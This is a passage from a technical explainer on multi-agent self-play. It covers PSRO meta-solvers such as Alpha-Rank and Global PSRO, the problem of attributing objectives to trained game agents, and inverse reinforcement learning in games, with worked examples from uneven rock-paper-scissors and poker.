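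*Alpha-Rank* avoids the selection problem by defining a solution that is always unique. In a symmetric two-player game, an arrow runs from each policy to every policy that beats it, and a random walk follows the arrows, very rarely going against one. A policy's weight is the share of time the walk spends at that policy. With more players or different roles, the walk moves between combinations of policies, and an arrow means that one player gains by switching policy. Almost all the weight falls on *sink components*, groups that the walk cannot leave by following arrows.

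In uneven rock-paper-scissors, Alpha-Rank's random walk goes around the cycle and spends a third of its time on each move, because the arrows show which move wins but not by how much. The resulting distribution is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even in this game.

Using it as a target for ordinary best responses can also fail. Suppose Hammer wins 55% of games against each of the other moves instead of 60%. Once the pool holds Rock, Paper and Scissors, the best response to an equal mix of them is Rock, which wins 58.3% of games. Rock is already in the pool, so training stops without finding Hammer, which beats every other move. Muller and colleagues prove that this method can fail with a similar five-strategy game.

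Their remedy is the *preference-based best response*, which maximizes the weighted share of opponents that a policy beats and ignores the margins of victory. Hammer beats all three moves and scores 1, while Rock beats only Scissors and scores 1/3. Hammer then joins the pool and receives all the weight.

The guarantees differ by method, and all of them assume finite games and exact responses:

| Meta-solver | Response | What the procedure reaches |
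|---|---|---|
| Nash | Best response | A Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games |
| Uniform | Best response | The same, but only in the limit |
| Alpha-Rank | Best response | Possibly not the game's alpha-Rank solution |
| Alpha-Rank | Preference-based | In symmetric two-player games, at least a cycle within the sink component |
| Coarse correlated | One per player | A coarse correlated equilibrium, with any number of players |
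| Correlated | One per recommendation | A correlated equilibrium, with any number of players |

When each player has a separate pool, preference-based responses can miss every sink component, but they find at least one whole component if each response must be new to the pool.

Alpha-Rank did better in practice than these caveats suggest. With ordinary best responses, it reduced exploitability about as fast as a Nash meta-solver in two-player Kuhn poker, and faster than the other methods Muller and colleagues tried in three-player Leduc poker. Evidently, a meta-solver can be useful for choosing training opponents even when its output is not the solution one wants.

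### Recent comparisons of meta-solvers

In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on meta-solvers that rely only on results within the pool. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. A solver with information about the rest of the game could sometimes finish in a few rounds.

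Their own method trains several candidate responses against different mixtures and estimates how exploitable the pool would be after adding each one. It keeps the best candidate, along with the opponent trained for that estimate. They compared it with the standard meta-solvers in 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. The table gives the estimated exploitability of the safest mixture each pool could form, averaged over four runs. *Anytime PSRO* chooses the pool mixture that is least exploitable by any opponent, in or outside the pool.

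| Meta-solver | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| Nash | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Alpha-Rank | 0.459 | 0.178 |
| Comparing candidates (Global PSRO) | 0.305 | 0.046 |

The final differences between Nash, Anytime PSRO and alpha-Rank were smaller than the variation between runs. Testing what a new policy adds to the pool mattered far more than which of those three targets it trained against. Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues designed to improve on pure Nash responses, did worst.

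In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had language models write the meta-solver. Their system repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that lower exploitability. The best program was complicated, but the researchers found they could remove much of it. The simplified version measures each policy's payoff relative to the pool's average, favors policies that have done better than average, and computes for longer as the pool grows. Both versions ranked in the top three in all 18 games when compared with uniform, Nash, alpha-Rank and other standard solvers. However, the search ran only once, and several test games were larger versions of the training games. All responses were also exact, so the ranking may change with trained networks.

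In games that are not zero-sum, a stricter equilibrium can make a better target. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) kept the pool's results as a game tree instead of a table. This let them compute subgame-perfect equilibria, in which play is sound even in positions the players never reach. In a bargaining game and an abstract game related to Goofspiel, training against these equilibria brought the pool toward equilibrium faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria.

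Naming a target does not guarantee that the sampled opponents match it. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) note in *Virtual Double Oracle* that practical systems rarely solve the pool's game exactly. They adjust the policies' weights for a limited number of steps, so the starting weights matter. An earlier online version of double oracle resets all weights to be equal whenever a policy joins, while *Virtual Double Oracle* gives the newcomer the weight it would have earned against the opponent's past play. If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the newcomer has earned 3, they play 33%, 17% and 50% of the time, whereas a reset would give each a third. A strong record can give the newcomer too much weight, so the method discounts past results. With a suitable discount, it could substantially reduce exploitability compared with equal resets in matrix games, poker and Goofspiel.

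## What objective can be attributed to the trained agent

PSRO lets a designer name a target before training starts. But that target belongs to the training procedure, and what comes out at the end is one or more frozen networks. What those networks can be said to pursue is a separate question. A statement like "the agent maximizes its win rate" can refer to any of three things:

- The *reward* is the number the training program gives out, such as one point for a win.
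- The *training objective* is the quantity the procedure pushes up. It is the reward averaged over the opponents the learner meets, plus any bonuses and minus any penalties.
- The *attributed objective* is whatever goal best explains how the finished agent plays.

In uneven rock-paper-scissors, a learner may end up playing Rock, Paper or Scissors depending on its opponent pool. The reward is the same in each case, and only the training objective differs. An attributed objective is useful only if it predicts play not yet observed, and "it tries to win" does not predict which of the three moves an agent will choose.

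### When a single objective fits

In a transitive game, the distinction hardly matters, because the objective of maximizing its rating explains a fully trained agent's behavior whichever opponents it trained against. The rating also predicts the agent's results against new opponents whose ratings are known.

An agent trained against a fixed mixture of opponents is best explained as maximizing its average result against that mixture. This explanation is incomplete without the mixture, which an observer can infer only roughly from the agent's play. In the uneven game, the payoff formulas show that Rock is a best response to any mixture with at least 25% Scissors and at most 50% Paper. An observer who sees an agent always play Rock, and assumes it maximizes its average result, can conclude only that it plays as if its opponents' mixture were in that range.

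An objective is harder to attribute when self-play cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues say that self-play sets and masters a series of objectives instead of optimizing one chosen in advance. If a single rating per player determines the results, improving on one of these objectives improves on all of them. In a cycle the objectives conflict, so the Paper checkpoint fits the goal of beating Rock and the Scissors checkpoint fits the goal of beating Paper. No single ranking is consistent with all these goals. The ratings for the uneven game, +8.3 points for Rock and 0 for Paper, predict that Rock wins 58.3% of games against Paper, but it wins 25%. The goal "beat your predecessor" fits every checkpoint, but it describes the training loop rather than the trained agent. Once frozen, the Paper checkpoint plays Paper against every opponent, including Scissors.

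When training produces a population, the objective may describe the mixture but none of its members. The mixture that double oracle finds in the uneven game is safe against any opponent, but its most common member, Paper, loses 75% of its games against Scissors. In games that may have no best agent, Balduzzi and colleagues treat the equilibrium mixture as a substitute for one.

Whether an objective can be attributed to a single agent also depends on where the randomizing takes place. Neural fictitious self-play trains one network to imitate a history of policies, so a description such as "it plays safely" can be true of that network. In the December 2018 matches, DeepMind drew a different AlphaStar agent for each game, so any such description could apply only to the group.

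### Why does an equilibrium player choose Paper half the time?

Suppose an agent has learned the equilibrium of uneven rock-paper-scissors and plays against a copy of itself. Every move wins 50% of the time. The agent would win just as often by always playing Rock, so the objective of winning as many of these games as possible does not explain why it plays Paper half the time.

Worst-case safety explains why the mixture gives paper half the weight. Any other mixture loses more than half its games to at least one of the three moves, so a player who wants the best guaranteed result must choose this one. This explanation depends on absent opponents, because it justifies paper's weight by what an opponent could do if that weight were lower or higher.

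An observer who overlooks this can badly misjudge the agent's objective. Suppose the observer thinks the agent expects each of the three moves equally often. Rock should then win 58.3% of games, Paper 50% and Scissors 41.7%, so an agent that cares only about winning should always play Rock. But this agent plays Paper half the time. To make all three moves equally attractive, the observer has to suppose that the agent likes Paper enough to give up 8.3 percentage points of win rate for it, and Scissors enough to give up 16.7. In fact the agent has no preference between moves and plays this way out of caution about its opponents.

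We cannot even tell from the mixture whether the agent is trying to win. If both players tried to lose, every payoff would change sign. All three moves would still earn zero against the mixture of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the same mixture would be the equilibrium.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure that has the same difficulty. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, scores a policy relative to a stated goal. For each possible average result, it takes the most random policy that achieves that result. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the agent's choices than uniform random guessing does. With three moves, the score ranges from 0 to ln 3, or about 1.1.

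If the goal is to win and the opponents are one of each move, always playing Rock gets the top score of 1.1, and so does always playing Scissors, even though Scissors has the worst possible average. This is deliberate, because the measure is meant to test whether a result could be an accident, and the worst possible result is no more accidental than the best. The paper acknowledges that one might prefer to give a policy like always playing Scissors a negative score.

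The equilibrium mixture scores zero because it wins 50% of games against these opponents, just as random play does. If the opponents play the equilibrium instead, every policy scores zero, since nothing the agent does changes its win rate. Against opponents who always play Scissors, the equilibrium mixture scores about 0.04, and the policy that fits it best leans toward losing. These scores are correct for a fixed environment, which is what the measure evaluates. The equilibrium player's skill shows only when the opponent can respond to its policy.

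### The same play from different beliefs

An agent that always plays Rock may want to win and expect a fairly even mix of opponents. It may want to win and expect only Scissors. It may also want to lose and expect only Paper, since Rock wins 25% of games against Paper, less than either other move. All three combinations of belief and desire produce identical play, so no number of recorded games can distinguish them.

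The agent's "belief" about its opponents is shorthand for whatever mixture of opponents would make its fixed policy sensible. A frozen network with no memory of earlier games does not revise that belief when an opponent turns out to be unusual. An observer can explain the same policy with a different mixture by also attributing a different objective to the agent.

The problem also arises outside games. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that an agent's reward and its way of making decisions cannot be inferred together from the same data, even with a preference for the simplest joint explanation. The observer needs an assumption from outside the data.

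To identify a trained agent's objective, researchers can read the training code, which lists the rewards and the rule for choosing opponents. They can also change the game and train the agent further, or look at the agent's own estimates of its chances. KataGo, for example, typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones. Its moves alone could not have shown whether it was playing to win and had misjudged the position or was indifferent to losing, but its estimates fit the first explanation and would be hard to reconcile with the second.

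### Recovering rewards from games

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from observed behavior. Every method needs a *behavioral model*, an assumption about how the reward leads to the behavior. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), most methods use one of three models. The first assumes that the agent is optimal, the second that it chooses better actions exponentially more often, and the third that it maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness.

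Even with the right model, several rewards usually fit the agent's behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal, as *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) notes, following earlier work. In games, "optimal" is also undefined until the other players' behavior is specified. The paper therefore replaces optimality with *regret*, the most a player could have gained by deviating while everyone else played as before.

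Their method also avoids committing to one reward. It predicts play that has no more regret than the observed play under every reward in a given family. Many predictions may qualify, and it picks the most random one. The method is better suited to forecasting behavior than to finding out what the players wanted.

Other researchers do try to recover the reward. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) assumes that both players use policies that protect them against the worst case, and looks for the most plausible reward that would make those policies correct. It tests this on a simple soccer game on a 20-square grid, where an observer who knows both players' complete policies has to work out where the goals are and how likely each player is to score from each square.

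The recovered reward depended heavily on what the observer assumed beforehand. Lin and colleagues applied six sets of assumptions to the same observed play, and the average error in the estimated scoring chances ranged from 0.03 to 0.45. They then had a new player plan its strategy from each recovered reward and face an opponent who knew the true one. With the weakest assumptions, the new player lost every game that had a winner. It won about half when the observer correctly assumed that the chance of scoring depended only on where the shooter stood.

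Some of the missing information was about actions the players never took. A player that could usually keep the ball while dribbling had no reason to shoot from far away, so its play gave little evidence of how good those shots would have been, and the estimates got worse.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows how loosely equilibrium behavior can constrain the rewards inferred from it. In its example, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare. The observer sees both choose the stag. If this is an equilibrium, neither hunter would do better by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag. This doesn't determine what a hunter would want if the other hunted the hare, so the observer can fill in those payoffs freely. Some choices create equilibria that the original game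 lacked, while others make the stag the best choice whatever the partner does. With a new partner, a hunter with one of these rewards would behave quite differently from the original hunter.

### How the assumed solution concept changes the answer

An observer of a game also has to choose a solution concept. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) requires the observer to know the concept in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. In its experiments, pairs of simulated players moved around a small grid toward their goals under four different concepts. The researchers then tried to recover the rewards with three methods: one built for the concept the players were using, an older one that always assumes a Nash equilibrium, and a single-agent one that treats the other player as part of the environment.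 The table gives the error in the recovered rewards on one of the two grids.

| How the players chose | Method for the right concept | Older Nash method | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, for the highest joint total | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| An equilibrium that is best for both | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| The correlated equilibrium with the highest total | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
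| The Nash equilibrium with the highest total | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

The matching method was far more accurate in every row, but the solution concept cannot be the whole reason, because in the last row the players were at a Nash equilibrium and the older Nash method still had an error of 0.104. The newer method also used the fact that the players had picked the equilibrium with the highest total reward, and it made different assumptions about what rewards usually look like.

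The effect of the solution concept alone is easier to see in uneven rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an observer knows that the game is zero-sum, that both players have the same options and that Rock always beats Scissors. The observer watches two copies of an agent play and wants to infer how often Paper beats Rock and how often Scissors beats Paper. Both true rates are 75%.

One observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, so any moves that the agent mixes must be equally good. Another follows Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, and assumes a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better moves more often but not always. Each move then has a probability proportional to

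e^(η × the move's expected payoff),

where a larger η means fewer mistakes. If the agent plays Paper twice as often as Rock, this observer concludes that Paper's expected payoff is higher by (ln 2)/η. The Nash observer concludes that the two payoffs are equal.

The table compares the two readings for three agents, with η = 10. One plays the exact equilibrium, another is the self-play learner with a penalty of τ = 0.1 for moving away from uniform play, and the third was trained with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) and p = 2. Each cell gives the inferred win rate of Paper against Rock, then that of Scissors against Paper.

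| Agent | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Nash reading | Quantal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 25%, 50%, 25% | 75%, 75% | 81.9%, 68.1% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 32.5%, 45.9%, 21.6% | 73.5%, 85.5% | 75%, 75% |
| PFSP | 42%, 50%, 8% | 57.8%, 92.2% | 56.9%, 59.5% |

Each observer interprets one agent correctly. The quantal reading is correct for the penalized learner because the penalty makes its resting point a quantal response equilibrium with η = 1/τ. Both readings are wrong for the PFSP agent, which was never at either kind of equilibrium. The observers can't detect their errors from the play, because each can find a game that fits the data perfectly.

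This matters for self-play because much of the work on inverse methods assumes equilibrium play, and most agents that self-play produces are not at a Nash equilibrium. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025), for instance, treats recorded games as samples from some Nash equilibrium. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Wang and Klabjan, 2018) allows for players who are known to make mistakes, but its method still compares them against Nash strategies.

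Freihaut and Ramponi also recommend adding a bonus for randomness, because it makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that the agent tries every action at least occasionally. Even then, Liao and colleagues count at most m + n − 2 independent equations from observed play when the players have m and n actions. With three actions each, that gives only four equations for the nine entries of a full payoff table. The observers above succeeded only because they already knew so much about the game.

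### Small mistakes about the opponent

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if the observer's description of the environment contains any error, however small, the standard models cannot guarantee that the recovered reward is even roughly similar to the true one. They study single agents in an environment whose rules of change are fixed, and a fixed opponent is part of such an environment.

A reward can contain large terms that cancel under the observer's assumptions. Suppose an observer believes that opponents play each move a third of the time, and the reward includes a bonus worth 50 wins whenever the agent's Rock meets Paper and an equal penalty whenever its Rock meets Rock. Under that belief the two terms cancel on average, so the observer cannot tell whether they are part of the agent's reward. But if opponents really play Paper one percentage point more often than Rock, the terms add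 an average of half a win each time the agent plays Rock, which is more than any difference in average reward between the moves in this pool without those terms.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that optimizing the recovered reward may lead to different behavior than optimizing the true one. According to Skalse and Abate, small errors in the observed policy can cause similar problems. Such errors are unavoidable in games that require randomized play, because the exact action probabilities can't be determined from a finite number of games.

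These are worst-case results that allow the reward to take almost any form, including forms few people would seriously propose, such as a bonus worth 50 wins for losing to Paper. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid some of the trouble, but the observer must then be sure not to rule out the true reward.

### Isn't the objective simply to win?

An observer of a self-play system can often be sure of the reward, because the designers wrote it. This suggests a simple reply to everything above. The reward is always winning and the opponents are part of the environment, so all these agents have the same objective and differ only in the environment they trained in. Similarly, a robot that learned to walk on carpet has the same objective as one that learned on ice.

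Much of this reply is right. A frozen opponent is part of the environment, as the poker paper *AlphaExploitem* also notes. Knowing the reward resolves several of the puzzles, since anyone who has read the training code can see that the equilibrium player does not prefer Paper and is not trying to lose. The reply also explains well why the agents differ, because the same reward produces different habits when the opponents are different.

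Saying that the agent wants to win is not enough to predict how it will play against opponents it has not met. An agent that trained against one opponent for each move keeps playing Rock when it meets someone who always plays Paper, and it loses 75% of its games. The claim that it still wants to win but is mistaken about its opponent could be made about any agent and any loss, so it rules nothing out. Predicting the result requires knowing the distribution of opponents used in training, and the explanation then becomes "it maximizes its average result against these opponents", which is the training objective.

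The comparison with the robot is also imperfect because an opponent can study the agent and adapt to beat it, as the KataGo attacks showed, while ice does not adapt to make the robot fall. If an agent that will face such opponents can be said to be trying to do anything, then doing well on average and doing well in the worst case are different objectives, even though the reward is one point per win in both cases.

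In the largest systems, winning is also not always the only source of reward. OpenAI Five earned reward for winning, but also for collecting gold, killing enemy heroes and damaging buildings, among other things. Berner and colleagues chose these extra rewards because they usually go along with winning and arrive much sooner. If the program chases a kill, we cannot tell from its games alone whether it does so because kills help to win the game or because kills earned reward directly.

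AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play creates a similar uncertainty. When the program avoids a strange but effective strategy, it may be because it never learned the strategy, because it predicts that opponents will counter it, or because the penalty outweighs the strategy's benefit. A penalty can also move the equilibrium, as it did for the learner with τ = 0.1 in uneven rock-paper-scissors. That learner's exact objective is to maximize its payoff against its current self, minus the penalty, so saying that it plays the safest strategy is only nearly true.

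OpenAI kept the game zero-sum despite its extra rewards by subtracting the other team's rewards from each team's own. A penalty for unusual play does not keep the game zero-sum, because both players can incur it in the same game. The usual guarantee that an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average then applies to the penalized payoff, and only approximately to the win rate.

### A poker agent that learned to exploit

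*AlphaExploitem* keeps the reward the same and deliberately changes the opponents. The agent plays three-card Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc hold'em. It trains with PPO against a league of its best past versions, a longer record of its other past versions, and a set of hand-written players with obvious flaws. One of the hand-written Leduc players raises 95% of the time, another calls every bet, and a third folds nearly every hand.

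Because the agent plays many games in a row against the same opponent, its memory of earlier games changes which behavior maximizes the average. Suppose a pool for uneven rock-paper-scissors contains one player who always chooses Scissors and one who always chooses Paper. An agent without memory can do no better than play Rock or Scissors, and it wins 62.5% of its games. An agent with memory can identify its opponent, then play Rock against the Scissors player and Scissors against the Paper player, and it wins 87.5%. The reward and the opponent distribution are the same in both cases. An observer who watched single games would think the agent preferred Rock in some and Scissors in others, and would have to watch whole sessions to see one consistent aim.

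To measure how much the memory mattered, the developers tested the finished agent both normally and with the earlier hands hidden, against the flawed players from training and against new ones. The table gives its average winnings, in big blinds per hand, over eight training runs.

| Opponents | With memory | With earlier hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
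| Leduc, new flawed players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, flawed players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new flawed players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

An agent trained only in a league of its past versions, with no flawed players and no memory, won about 0.5 per hand against the training opponents in Leduc and about 0.03 in Kuhn. The full system won at least twice as much, but much of its gain in Leduc disappeared when the agent could not see earlier hands. Training against flawed opponents rewarded the agent for exploiting their habits, but the agent also needed a way to recognize those habits.

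Finding and exploiting opponents' habits is therefore a good objective to attribute to this agent, and a better one than playing the equilibrium. An equilibrium player would not change its strategy after seeing an opponent fold twenty times. In Leduc, the agent earned more from the flawed players than an equilibrium player would, even with its memory hidden. The description also held up when tested on opponents outside the pool, though many of these were variations on the training styles, such as a slightly less aggressive version of the player who always raises.

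The evidence on safety is weaker. The developers played the agent against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. They take this as a sign that learning to exploit opponents had not made it weak. But a good result against an equilibrium player does not show that an agent is hard to exploit. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays Scissors also breaks even against the equilibrium mixture, but loses every game to Rock. In poker, the test detects some blunders, such as folding a hand that is certain to win, because they lose money against any sensible opponent, but it misses habits that only a specially chosen opponent would punish.

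An agent that adapts also gives its opponents a new way to exploit it. An opponent could fold for 50 hands to encourage bluffing, then start calling. One of the new Kuhn players alternated between wild and timid play every 50 hands, but it did so regardless of what the agent did. None of the hand-written players was designed to mislead the agent.
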